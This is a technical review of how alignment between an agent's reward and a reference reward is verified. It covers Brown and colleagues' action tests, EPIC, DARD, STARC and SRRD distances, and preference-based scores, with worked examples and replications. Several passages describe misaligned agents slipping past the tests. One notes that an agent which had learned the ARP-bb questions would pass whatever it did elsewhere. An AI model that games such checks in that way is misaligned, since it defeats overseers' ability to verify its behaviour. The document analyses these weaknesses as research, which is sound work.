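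An exactly aligned agent takes only optimal actions, so it always passes, even when the reference agent is indifferent between options. The agent in the ferry example would pass here, although the test on weights wrongly failed it. An agent that is only ε-aligned can fail because the rules have no tolerance. The experiments were mainly about the opposite error, misaligned agents that pass.

### The three rules

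The first rule uses critical states, an idea from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. On an empty motorway, it hardly matters whether a car speeds up a little or slows down a little. If the car in front brakes hard, only a few actions are any good. Huang and colleagues wanted to show people a trained policy's own critical states, so that they could judge how far to trust it. Brown and colleagues use the reference agent's critical states instead:

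1. Compute the optimal values Q∗(s, a) under the reference reward.
2. In each state, subtract the average of Q∗(s, a) over all actions from the value of the best action.
3. Ask for an action in every state where this gap is larger than a threshold t.

A tester could also ask the agent for its own critical states and compare the two lists. Brown and colleagues rejected this because two agents with the same policy can have rewards on different scales, so their gaps can't be compared. Huang and colleagues also defined a state as critical if the policy's choice there has low entropy, meaning that it is nearly always the same. They found this definition less reliable, because a policy trained to act as randomly as possible can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. The definition is also useless for a policy that never randomises, because it makes every state critical.

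The second rule is set cover optimal teaching (SCOT), the more accurate of the two methods in Brown and Niekum's teaching experiment. As a test, it works as follows:

1. Compute the half-spaces that make up the reference policy's consistent reward set, and prune the redundant ones.
2. Run the reference policy several times from each starting state, for a fixed number of steps. For each trajectory, list the half-spaces that a learner could infer from its actions.
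3. Pick the trajectory that covers the most half-spaces, then the one that covers the most of those left, and so on until none is left.
4. Hide the actions on the chosen trajectories and ask the agent what it would do in each state along them.

Finding the smallest set of trajectories that covers everything is a set cover problem, which has no known fast solution. The greedy choice in step 3 is a standard approximation whose first n picks cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best n trajectories could cover. The starting state can make a large difference to what a demonstration conveys. In the six-cell grid described earlier, one demonstration does not rule out that white and grey cells are equally good, while a demonstration from the top right corner conveys the whole consistent reward set.

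The third rule, ARP-bb, applies the aligned reward polytope to a black-box agent. The tester computes the matrix Δ, prunes its redundant rows, and asks the agent for an action in each state that produced a remaining row.

All three rules require the tester to solve only one planning problem, the reference agent's own. Critical states take the least computation, because the tester needs only the optimal values. ARP-bb also requires the expected feature counts and a series of linear programs to prune Δ. SCOT takes the most computation, because it requires the same pruning plus the trajectories and the greedy selection.

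### A worked example

Brown and colleagues illustrated the rules on the island, where the goal is worth 50, each land cell −1 and each water cell −50. Two preference questions are enough for an exact test there. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter the water. Brown and colleagues found a similar pair for a grid with lava in place of water. The three rules for action questions each chose different states.

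An island with only four land cells, A to D, shows why:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Water | D |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move off the edge leaves it where it is. As before, γ is 0.9 and a run ends at the goal or in the water. From D, the best route is up to C, left to B and A, and down to the goal. The last column of the next table gives the gaps after rescaling the reward weights to a length of 1.

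| Cell | Best action | Value | Gap | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Down | 44.0 | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| B | Left | 38.6 | 24.7 | 0.35 |
| C | Left | 33.7 | 4.3 | 0.06 |
| D | Up | 29.4 | 20.8 | 0.29 |

With a threshold of 0.2 on the rescaled gaps, the critical states are B and D, the two cells where the agent can step into the water. A threshold of 0.07 would add A, and a threshold of 0 would add C as well.

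Each cell has three suboptimal actions, so Δ has 12 rows. Ten of them compare the best action with one that wastes time. With the features in the order goal, land, water, these ten are all positive multiples of (1, −10, 0). They require the goal to be worth more than ten times a land cell, which is the value of walking forever. The other two rows compare the best action with stepping into the water:

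- at B: (0.81, 0.9, −0.9);
- at D: (0.6561, 2.439, −0.9).

The row for B is redundant because it equals the row for D plus 0.1539 · (1, −10, 0). Two rows remain, the same as the number of preference questions on the larger island. One comes from D, and the other could come from any cell. A program that works through the cells in alphabetical order and deletes later duplicates will keep the copy from A, and ARP-bb then selects A and D.

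With SCOT, a trajectory from D to the goal covers both half-spaces, so the tester needs only that one. The trajectory passes through all four cells, so the test has four questions.

### Agents that slip through

Suppose an agent has weights of (0, 1, −50), so it gets reward for walking and none for reaching the goal. Every way of walking forever is equally good by its own reward. It might follow the reference agent's route as far as A and then push against the edge forever, which loses 54 by the reference reward. This agent passes the test on critical states because it gives the right answers at B and D, but it fails under the other two rules because of its answer at A.

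A second agent behaves perfectly except at B, where it steps into the water and loses 84.6. It passes ARP-bb, which has no question at B, and fails under the other two rules. A strictly rational agent would act like this only if it were indifferent between the goal, the water and walking forever. But an imperfectly trained policy could easily choose the wrong action in one cell.

The first agent also shows that duplicate rows of Δ do not make equally good questions. If the pruning had kept the copy of (1, −10, 0) from D instead of A, ARP-bb would have been a single question at D, and the walking enthusiast would have passed. A test on weights gives the same result whichever copy is kept.

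Even a rational agent with no ties can pass ARP-bb while misaligned. For example, a path might fork, with the left branch leading to a junction where the walker can take either an apple or a pear, and the right branch leading, after the same number of steps, to half of each. The reference agent values apples at 2 and pears at 1, so it goes left and takes the apple. After rescaling, the rows for the fork and the junction are identical, since both require apples to be worth more than pears. If the pruning keeps the fork rather than the junction, an agent that values apples at 1 and pears at 2 passes the test, because it also goes left to get a whole pear. At the junction, it then takes the pear instead of the apple.

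The proof for the test on weights does not carry over to action questions because each row of Δ assumes that the agent will follow the reference policy after its first action, but an agent that answers "left" bases that answer on its own plan for later actions. A SCOT trajectory that starts at the fork would also include the junction and expose this agent, even though the second question is redundant in terms of the half-spaces.

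### Results on random grids

To compare the methods more widely, Brown and colleagues generated random gridworlds with different sizes and numbers of features, 50 for each setting. In each gridworld, they drew 50 random reward vectors from the unit sphere and tested the resulting misaligned agents. They measured accuracy as one minus the false positive rate and set the threshold for critical states to 0.2.

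| Method | Size of test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | One question | Perfect |
| Preferences between trajectories | More than one question | Perfect |
| ARP-bb | Small; grows with the number of features | High, with some false positives |
| SCOT | Much more than one question, but fewer than critical states | Nearly perfect, with occasional false positives |
| Critical states | Grows with the size of the grid | Depends strongly on t |

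The perfect scores in the first two rows follow from the theorem about these tests, so those scores mostly confirm that the code was correct. The informative results are in the rows for the action rules.

The number of critical-state questions rose with the size of the grid, even when the number of features stayed the same. A bigger grid has more cells next to something dangerous, and the rule selects all of them, although they may all test the same preference. Pruning the rows of Δ removes this repetition, so the number of rows for ARP-bb depends mainly on how many features the reward has.

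The threshold t was also hard to choose. A small t gave better accuracy but required many more questions, while a large t let through significantly more misaligned agents. Brown and colleagues chose 0.2 to keep false positives low without making the test too long. A tester with a new environment would have to find a suitable value again, and would need a collection of misaligned agents to do so.

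The paper is inconsistent about whether SCOT or ARP-bb is more accurate. Its appendix describes SCOT's accuracy as nearly perfect and ARP-bb's only as high, which favours SCOT. The accompanying plots do not help much, because all four panels are captioned "ARP black-box queries". Still, there is good reason to expect SCOT to be more accurate, because its questions cover whole trajectories, and the extra questions can catch agents like the pear lover at the fork. If so, a tester who uses ARP-bb instead asks fewer questions but gets a few more false positives.

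### The replication

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, repeated the gridworld experiments for ReScience C, a journal that publishes replications. They rewrote the whole pipeline from scratch, though they consulted the original code and often asked the original team for details. They also tried a non-linear relation between features and reward, and a larger set of actions. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* reports high accuracy with few questions, and low false positive and false negative rates, across the algorithms and heuristics. This makes it unlikely that the original results came from a programming error.

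A theory built on weighted sums can still handle some non-linear rewards. If every cell has exactly one colour, any reward that depends only on colour is a weighted sum of colour indicators, whatever formula produced the numbers. A tester who uses those indicators as features can compute valid half-spaces as before. Non-linear rewards are a hard test of the theory only when cells combine several features and the reward depends on the combination.

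Adding actions can make the rule for critical states miss a dangerous state, because the gap is an average over all actions. At D on the four-cell island, stepping into the water lowers the value by 75.4 and each of the two other mistakes lowers it by 3.9, so the average over four actions is 20.8. If the agent had three more actions that only waste a step, the average would fall to 13.6, or 0.19 after rescaling. D would then drop below the threshold of 0.2, though stepping into the water would be just as harmful, and B would be the only critical state left. An agent with weights of (50, −20, −10), whose reward penalizes walking much more than water, would pass because it goes left at B, where the goal is two steps away, even though it takes the short way out through the water from D. Replacing the average with the value of the worst action would avoid this dilution, but the tester would still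 have to choose a threshold.

### How hard the simulated agents were to catch

Agents with random rewards tend to be very different from the reference agent, which makes high accuracy in these experiments less impressive. On the four-cell island, about 92% of weight vectors drawn uniformly from the unit sphere belong to misaligned agents. Roughly half of these agents have rewards that favor walking forever, and all the others step into the water at D. If agents break ties at random, a single question at D catches 83% of the misaligned ones. Questions at the two critical states, B and D, catch 94%, and questions at the two ARP-bb states catch them all.

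An agent trained to please the reference agent would mostly err in rare situations, or in trade-offs where its weights are slightly off. The random draws contain few agents with slightly wrong weights. They contain none that err mostly in rare situations, because every simulated agent acts optimally under some linear reward. Brown and colleagues recommend the action rules for agents that may not be perfectly rational, but did not simulate any. The agent that errs only at B shows how much this omission could matter for ARP-bb, which has the fewest questions and so leaves the most states unchecked.

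The worlds were also small enough for the tester to compute the optimal value of every action in every state. In a large or continuous world, the tester would have to estimate these values, and an error could put a question in the wrong place or mark a correct answer as wrong.

None of the simulated agents was trying to pass the test. On the four-cell island, an agent that had learned the ARP-bb questions would pass by moving down at A and up at D, whatever it did at B and C.

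## Simulations of which reward distance predicts regret

The proofs show that regret shrinks to zero as the reward distance does, but their constants are too large for a tester to predict how much regret a distance of 0.05 or 0.5 would cause in practice. Several groups have therefore measured the distances between rewards, trained policies on the same rewards, and checked whether small distances went with good policies.

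### Training a policy and watching it

Most of these experiments compare reward distances against the older method they were meant to replace, which trains a new policy on the learned reward and adds up what that policy earns under the reference reward. The results include both this method's false negatives, which come from poor training, and its false positives.

In an experiment by Wulfe and colleagues, an agent has to steer to a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on the reference reward earned 9.61 on average (standard error 0.41), and policies trained on a shaped version of it earned 12.0 (standard error 0.20). Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so the gap must come from bad training. Comparing the two rewards by returns alone would wrongly rank the reference reward below the shaped version.

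Training policies also takes longer than computing EPIC. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues needed over four hours to train policies on five rewards, three times each. A quick version of EPIC compared all 25 pairs of these rewards in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide.

### The point maze

The main test of EPIC used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for it by four methods, all using data generated from the reference reward. The first, regression, fitted the reward to reward labels, and the second fitted it to preferences between trajectories. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a policy's while the policy learns to imitate the expert. The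 reward depended only on the state in one version and on both the state and the action in the other.

They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the reference under three coverage distributions: transitions from a policy that moves at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall moved. The table gives distances multiplied by 1,000.

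| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixed | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

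For the four learned rewards, the distances separate the good rewards from the bad ones under every coverage distribution. They also predict the results in the test maze, although they were computed only from the original maze. The regression reward's distance of 35.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.997, and the state-only adversarial reward's distance of 572 corresponds to 0.35.

Within the good group, the distances predict regret less well. The preference reward is further from the reference than the regression reward is, but it led to a higher return in the test maze than either of them, and its 95% interval doesn't overlap with the reference's. No learned reward can be better than the reference by the reference's own standard, so this too is an effect of training, and differences of a point or so in return mean little here. Four rewards in two widely separated groups are also few data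 points. Gleave and colleagues added more by measuring rewards at intermediate stages of learning, where distance and regret also rose and fell together.

The adversarial rewards show that watching a policy can mislead a tester about its reward. The policies trained alongside these rewards earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as much as an expert. A tester who watched only those policies would have passed both rewards, but new policies trained on the same rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only on the transitions that the original policies took.

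EPIC also depended less on coverage than the two simpler measures. By the nearest-equivalent measure, the state-only adversarial reward was 96 times as far from the reference as the preference reward with random coverage, and twice as far with expert coverage. The same ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 by the correlation of episode totals, and from 8 to 5 by EPIC.

### A reward built to fool the distance

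The last row of the table is Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make their own method fail. It is identical to the reference reward except near one spot, far away on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to.

Mirage is closer to the reference than any of the learned rewards with random coverage, and as close as the reference is to itself with expert coverage, but policies trained on it earn −30.4. Only the mixed coverage shows that Mirage is a poor match, because the expert's moves take the point around the wall and the random moves then take it off the expert's path.

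Random coverage produced one warning sign that expert coverage did not. The 95% interval for Mirage ran from 3.5 to 35.2, whereas the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of the mean. The Mirage estimate presumably depended on how often the sampled trajectories reached the spot.

The mixture worked because it happened to reach the place where the reward was wrong. A tester who doesn't know where that is can't be sure that any particular mixture will reach it. Watching a trained policy has the same limitation, as Gleave and colleagues point out, because any method that treats the reward as a black box can only find errors on the transitions it visits.

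### A comparison of 223 measures

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on small random worlds with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They combined different ways to remove shaping, normalise and measure distance into 223 measures, and applied these to 49,152 pairs of random reward functions. They then computed each measure's correlation with regret. Regret here is the loss, under one reward, from following the other reward's optimal policy.

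| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the root of the sum of squares | 0.856 |
| STARC, with the sum of absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonical form, with the largest absolute value | 0.052 |

If these are ordinary linear correlations, a linear fit to EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret, and one to the better STARC distance for about 76%. STARC's canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and distance. The choice of normalisation and distance also matters. In the last row of the table, a poor choice made EPIC's canonical form almost useless for predicting regret.

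Part of STARC's advantage may come from ignoring impossible transitions. A variant of STARC that removes shaping but not redistribution did as well as the full version when each transition was weighted by its probability, which gives impossible transitions zero weight. EPIC and DARD averaged over all states equally, in worlds where few transitions were possible. EPIC might therefore have done better with the coverage its inventors recommend, which leaves out impossible transitions.

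Two rewards can share a best policy and still rank the other policies differently, so some of the remaining variation doesn't reflect flaws in the distances. A correlation over all pairs also doesn't measure how many bad rewards would pass a test with a given distance threshold.

### When a true distance of 0 comes out as 0.9

A computer can calculate a STARC distance exactly in small environments but has to estimate it from samples in larger ones. Skalse and colleagues estimated it in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, using a version of STARC that ranges from 0 to 2.

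| Compared with the reference reward | True distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Its shaped version | 0 | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | Unknown | 1.26 |
| A random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Its exact opposite | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates put the rewards in the right order, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that the error is not a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. They suspect that the estimates are too high because the method sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. But the estimate for the opposite reward is too low, which positive noise would not explain. Independent noise in the two rewards would explain both errors, because it makes any two rewards look less related than they are and moves every estimated distance towards 1.41.

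The size of the error matters a great deal when setting a pass mark. A mark of 0.5 would fail the shaped version, even though it is a perfect reward. A mark of 1.0 would pass it, but would pass other rewards too. Two normalised rewards at an angle θ are √(2 − 2cos θ) apart, so an estimate of 0.90 means that noise reduced the cosine from 1 to 0.60. If noise shrinks other cosines by the same factor, a reward with an estimated distance of 1.0 has a true distance of about 0.57. A tester could measure the noise in advance by comparing the reference with shaped copies of itself, and could reduce it by taking more samples.

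### Learned rewards and impossible moves

Wulfe and colleagues tested whether DARD predicts returns better than EPIC does when the rewards are learned. They used the bouncing balls and a modified Reacher, and averaged the results over five runs. The distances below are for random coverage, again multiplied by 1,000. One artificial reward equalled the shaped reference on possible moves and was pure noise on impossible ones.

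| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Reference | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| | Noise on impossible moves | 642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| | Regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| | Preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Reference | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| | Noise on impossible moves | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| | Regression | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| | Preferences | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

With the bouncing balls, the regression reward's EPIC distance from the reference is about as large as an unrelated reward's would be, yet policies trained on the regression reward are excellent. On Reacher, the preference reward has a smaller EPIC distance than the regression reward, but policies trained on it earn less than half as much. Impossible moves probably cause these mismatches. When Wulfe and colleagues included such moves in the training data for regression, the regression reward's EPIC distance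 with the bouncing balls fell from 690 to 14.4.

Wulfe and colleagues explain that EPIC did so well in the point maze because the maze's reference reward depends only on the current state and action. The learned rewards therefore largely ignore the next state, so it makes little difference whether the agent could really have reached that state.

Only DARD did badly in that maze. It gave a regression reward a distance of 195, compared with 14.8 for EPIC. The point moves through the maze in tiny steps, so DARD was comparing mostly noise. With steps five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 16.3 and EPIC's to 6.3. Wulfe and colleagues had also lengthened the steps in Reacher and added a bonus for reaching the goal, to make neighbouring rewards differ more, so the table shows DARD under conditions that suit it.

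They also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns, though some rewards close to the reference produced poor policies because they gave little guidance before the agent reached the goal, and training ended too soon. Others were far from the reference under random coverage because they hardly penalised large movements, but their policies did well by moving quickly to the goal and staying there.

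DARD needs a model of the environment, and errors in a learned model can hide differences between rewards. With expert coverage on Reacher, replacing the simulator with a learned model reduced the regression reward's distance from 184 to 143. Wulfe and colleagues warn of a worse case in driving, where a model trained on data with few collisions might never predict one. Two rewards that differ only on collisions could then appear equivalent, unless the comparison data contain collisions.

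### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Nyanhongo and colleagues compared SRRD with EPIC and DARD when rewards are available for only a few transitions. In two worlds built on a 20-by-20 grid, they sampled transitions from a reward and a shaped version of it, then measured the distance between the two, which should be 0. Over 200 trials per setting, SRRD needed the fewest transitions to approach 0. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, less than 10% of all conceivable transitions were available, and EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation that ignores shaping.

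This experiment tests only whether a measure assigns small distances to equivalent rewards, so a measure that always returned 0 would get a perfect score. A second experiment also tested whether the distances could be used to tell different rewards apart. A program tried to identify the agent each reward came from by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24. For hand-written rewards in the video game StarCraft II, the accuracies were 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. The gaps were usually smaller for rewards inferred from behaviour. Neither experiment measured regret, so whether SRRD predicts regret better than EPIC or DARD remains open.

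The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers distances particularly suitable for evaluation without training when reference rewards are available. However, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relation between a reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward and how well it scored on the benchmark. The comparison used the best reward from each round of methods that repeatedly revise a reward function. The rank correlation was −0.08 on ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated movement tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. The revisions also did not bring the rewards closer to the reference.

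The set-up may have contributed to this. The coverage came only from competent policies, the kind under which Mirage looked perfect. The distances also used 1,024 transitions and 128 samples for the canonical form, compared with 32,768 of each in the point maze. But the result is compatible with the theory, since a large EPIC distance does not imply any regret. Someone who designs a reward to be easy to learn from also has no reason to imitate the reference.

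### Choosing a pass mark

A tester who uses a distance as a test with a tolerance has to choose a threshold below which a reward passes. Gleave and colleagues' results for unusual coverage distributions in the point maze show how much this threshold depends on the data. The regression reward in this table trains good policies, and the other two rewards train bad ones.

| Coverage | Regression | Adversarial, state and action | Mirage |
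|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 26 | 894 | 397 |
| Random policy | 36 | 776 | 17 |
| Random policy, with states, actions and next states shuffled | 128 | 771 | 42 |
| Policy that goes to the wrong corner | 206 | 669 | 0.05 |
| Arbitrary states, mostly impossible transitions | 398 | 628 | 0.06 |
| Random policy confined to a tiny square away from the goal | 705 | 558 | 0.03 |

With mixed coverage, a pass mark of 100 gives the correct result for all three. With random coverage, Mirage wrongly passes. In the last four rows, the good reward fails and Mirage passes. Gleave and colleagues say that the ranking of the four learned rewards changed under only one of these four distributions, but their numbers show that it changed under two, because the two adversarial rewards also swap places under the wrong-corner policy.

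A pass mark also doesn't transfer between tasks or types of coverage. Under DARD with random coverage, the preference reward for the bouncing balls has a distance of 110 and trains good policies, while the preference reward for Reacher has a distance of 63.5 and trains bad ones. On Reacher alone, any mark between 49.7 and 63.5 separates the regression reward from the preference reward under random coverage. Under expert coverage, their distances are 184 and 251, so the same mark would fail both.

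The proven bounds are too loose to predict regret from a measured distance. With γ = 0.99, as in the point maze, EPIC's regret bound for finite worlds is at least 1,600 times the distance times the typical size of a reward. Regression's reward had a distance of 0.036, which gives a bound of at least 57 times the typical reward size, but the observed difference in total return was only 0.28.

A tester therefore has to fix the coverage and sample size in advance, then calibrate the pass mark for each task. Shaped copies of the reference show how large a distance noise alone can produce, and rewards with known flaws in different parts of the environment show which flaws the test can detect with that coverage. To connect the mark to a tolerance ε, the tester also has to train policies on some of the rewards and measure their losses, which brings back the computation and errors of the older method.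 Calibration is worthwhile mainly when there are many more rewards to check, such as successive versions of the same learned reward, and even then it gives no guarantee for flaws in places the coverage never reaches.

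## Studies with human preferences and judgements

Almost every test so far started from a known reference reward. People can rarely write down their own reward, but they can say which of two car journeys they would rather take, or whether a car did the right thing at a crossing. A tester then has to infer that reward from their judgements, some of which will be mistaken.

### From preferences to a test

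Brown and colleagues build a test from a person's preferences in four steps.

1. *Elicit preferences.* A program shows the person pairs of trajectories and asks which is better, choosing each pair to reveal as much as possible about the person's reward weights. It produces a list of answers and a probability distribution over the weights.
2. *Remove duplicates.* The program sometimes repeats a question, because it allows for mistakes in the answers.
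3. *Drop close calls.* The tester estimates the difference in value between the two trajectories, using the average weights from the distribution, and drops the question if the difference is below ε. An agent within the tolerance might answer such a question differently from the person.
4. *Remove redundant questions.* Each answer confines the weights to a half-space, so the linear programs described earlier can find the questions that add nothing to the others.

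An agent passes if it gives the same answer as the person to every remaining question. The person answers questions only while the tester is building the test, which the tester can then use on any number of agents. The method also works in continuous worlds, where the tester cannot compute rows of Δ for every state.

### Why comparing two bad options is too strict

As the example with the path and the mud showed, an aligned agent can fail a question about a path longer than the usual one. Suppose the program asks a person with weights (−1, −5) to compare the mud with the usual three-cell path, and also with pointless detours over four and five cells. The person prefers the path each time, but the aligned agent with weights (−1, −3) does not:

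| Path compared with the mud | Gap for the person | Agent's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Three cells | 2.061 | Path |
| Four cells | 1.405 | Mud |
| Five cells | 0.814 | Mud |

The agent fails the test because of two questions about options that neither it nor the person would choose. The aligned reward polytope has no rows for such questions, but elicitation programs often include comparisons of two bad trajectories. When Brown and colleagues generated extra questions at random and answered them with the average weights, the test became so strict that almost no reward passed.

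Raising ε can help. With ε = 1, the tester drops the five-cell question, but the agent still fails on the four-cell one. With ε = 2, only the three-cell question remains and the agent passes. But this filter depends only on the gap between the two options, not on whether either option is good, so it can remove useful questions along with unfair ones. For future work, Brown and colleagues suggest the more direct remedy of comparing trajectories that are optimal under the estimated reward with random worse ones.

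### The driving experiments

Brown and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator, where each question shows two possible paths for a car near another car. In the main experiment, a program with hidden reward weights answered in place of a person. They built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of its answers, with values of ε from 0 to 5, and repeated the experiment ten times with new weights. The best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of these kept only six of the original 100 questions. More answers improved accuracy, but only slightly beyond 50.

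To measure accuracy, the researchers needed to know which rewards were really aligned, but nobody can check a policy in every state of a continuous world. Each run of the elicitation program produced over 1,000 questions, so they labelled a reward as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on all of these except the close calls. They drew the rewards from around the hidden one and adjusted the spread until about half were aligned, so a test that passed every reward would have been about 50% accurate.

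These labels come from the same kind of question as the test. The perfect scores show that six answers can predict a thousand others, which is useful, but not that the cars would drive well. The scores also can't show whether the questions are too strict, because the labels are equally strict.

The pilot study used real preferences, which the authors supplied themselves. There was no hidden reward to compare with, so they computed the best trajectory under each candidate reward and labelled the reward as aligned if the driving looked reasonable. Accuracy peaked at 72%, with ε at about 1. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because they had again aimed for an even split between aligned and misaligned rewards. With smaller values of ε, the test failed too many rewards labelled as aligned, and with larger values it passed too many of the others.

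Brown and colleagues call this labelling procedure "unjustified", because one good trajectory gives no information about states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches. Some of the test's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels. If a reward produced one good drive but would cause crashes elsewhere, a test that rejected it would be right but would be marked wrong. The answers that Brown and colleagues gave may also have been less consistent than a program's, or may have depended on things the features left out. Because both the labels and the source of the answers changed, the drop from 100% to 72% doesn't show how much harder real people are to work with.

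### Scoring a reward by its agreement with a person

A test that demands the right answer to every question cannot tell a near miss from a complete failure. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score instead, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or compares some pairs of them, and the tester works out how the reward would order the same pairs. The score is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

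(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, Q the number they put in opposite orders, X the number that tie only under the reward, and Y the number that tie only for the person. It is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking.

In the paper's example, a reward function gives 10 to a safe car trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash has an average reward of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The person's ranking of the four options and the reward function's ranking agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

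The score depends on how many pairs are in the wrong order, but not on which ones. Suppose another reward ranks staying parked first, then the safe trip, the gamble and the crash. It also has one pair in the wrong order, so it scores 0.67 too. A car with the first reward makes the safe trip whenever it can, but a car with the second always stays parked. Like a STARC distance, the coefficient can't replace a test of exact alignment.

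Muslimani and colleagues proved that scaling a reward never changes its score. Shaping doesn't change the score for infinite trajectories either, provided that the two options in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, the potential of the starting states can reverse a preference. The score also depends on which trajectories are compared, just as reward distances depend on coverage. They recommend a varied sample, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

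If a reference reward is available, it can replace the person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) used the coefficient this way to compare five reward-learning methods on three simulated movement tasks. Scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.88, and no method came first on all three tasks.

### Does the score help people choose rewards?

In the 2025 paper's user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. They were supposed to match the preferences of an expert, who had ranked 12 trajectories. When they saw only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked it 93% of the time, and their average rating of the mental workload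 fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the expert's ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that the coefficient helps practitioners choose reward functions, not that it captures what a person wants.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used real judgements and a harder task. One author gave preferences between 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander, and 11 practitioners then tuned eight reward weights to match these preferences. Five practitioners saw the total reward of each clip under their current weights, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the target pad 20% of the time for the first group and 63% for the second, a statistically significant difference.

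The groups were very small, though. The first group had five people, and its average of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20. This is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked that often, the group's average would have doubled.

The same paper trained a reward model to maximise agreement with the person's 148 answers, measured by a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained with this reward model landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual training method (not a significant difference) and 100% for the simulator's built-in reward.

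### When people judge a trajectory by where it leads

These methods all treat a preference as evidence about the reward collected along a trajectory. But someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to stay healthy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) warn that an assistant may learn from such choices to value the means, here eating vegetables, for its own sake.

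Marklund and colleagues assume that a person values a clip at the total reward collected on it plus the value of the state where it ends, which covers everything the person expects to follow. The usual method of learning rewards from preferences leaves out the value of the final state. They proved that if people compare single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the usual method learns each state's value, up to a constant, instead of its reward (Theorem 2).

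They use a world with three states to show how much damage this can do. The following numbers fit their example:

| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Mixture: 93% reward, 7% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway state | −1 | 18.6 | 0.37 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 |

From the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds one time in 100 and takes the agent to the halfway state. There it can stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.19 per step. The halfway state is unpleasant in itself but has a high value because the goal is only one step away.

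An agent that learns the mixture in the last column can earn 0.37 per step by staying halfway, but only 0.20 by going round. It therefore stays halfway forever and earns −1 per step by the true reward, the lowest average possible in this world. By Theorem 1, any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and reaching the goal takes long enough.

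A preference test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a tester shows the person two clips that start in the common state, one that reaches the halfway state and one that stays put. The person prefers the first clip, so the tester concludes that the halfway state has a higher reward than the common state. If an agent with exactly the person's reward answers by adding up the rewards in each clip, it compares −1 with 0 and fails, which is a false negative. The agent with the mixture compares 0.37 with 0 and passes, which is a false positive.

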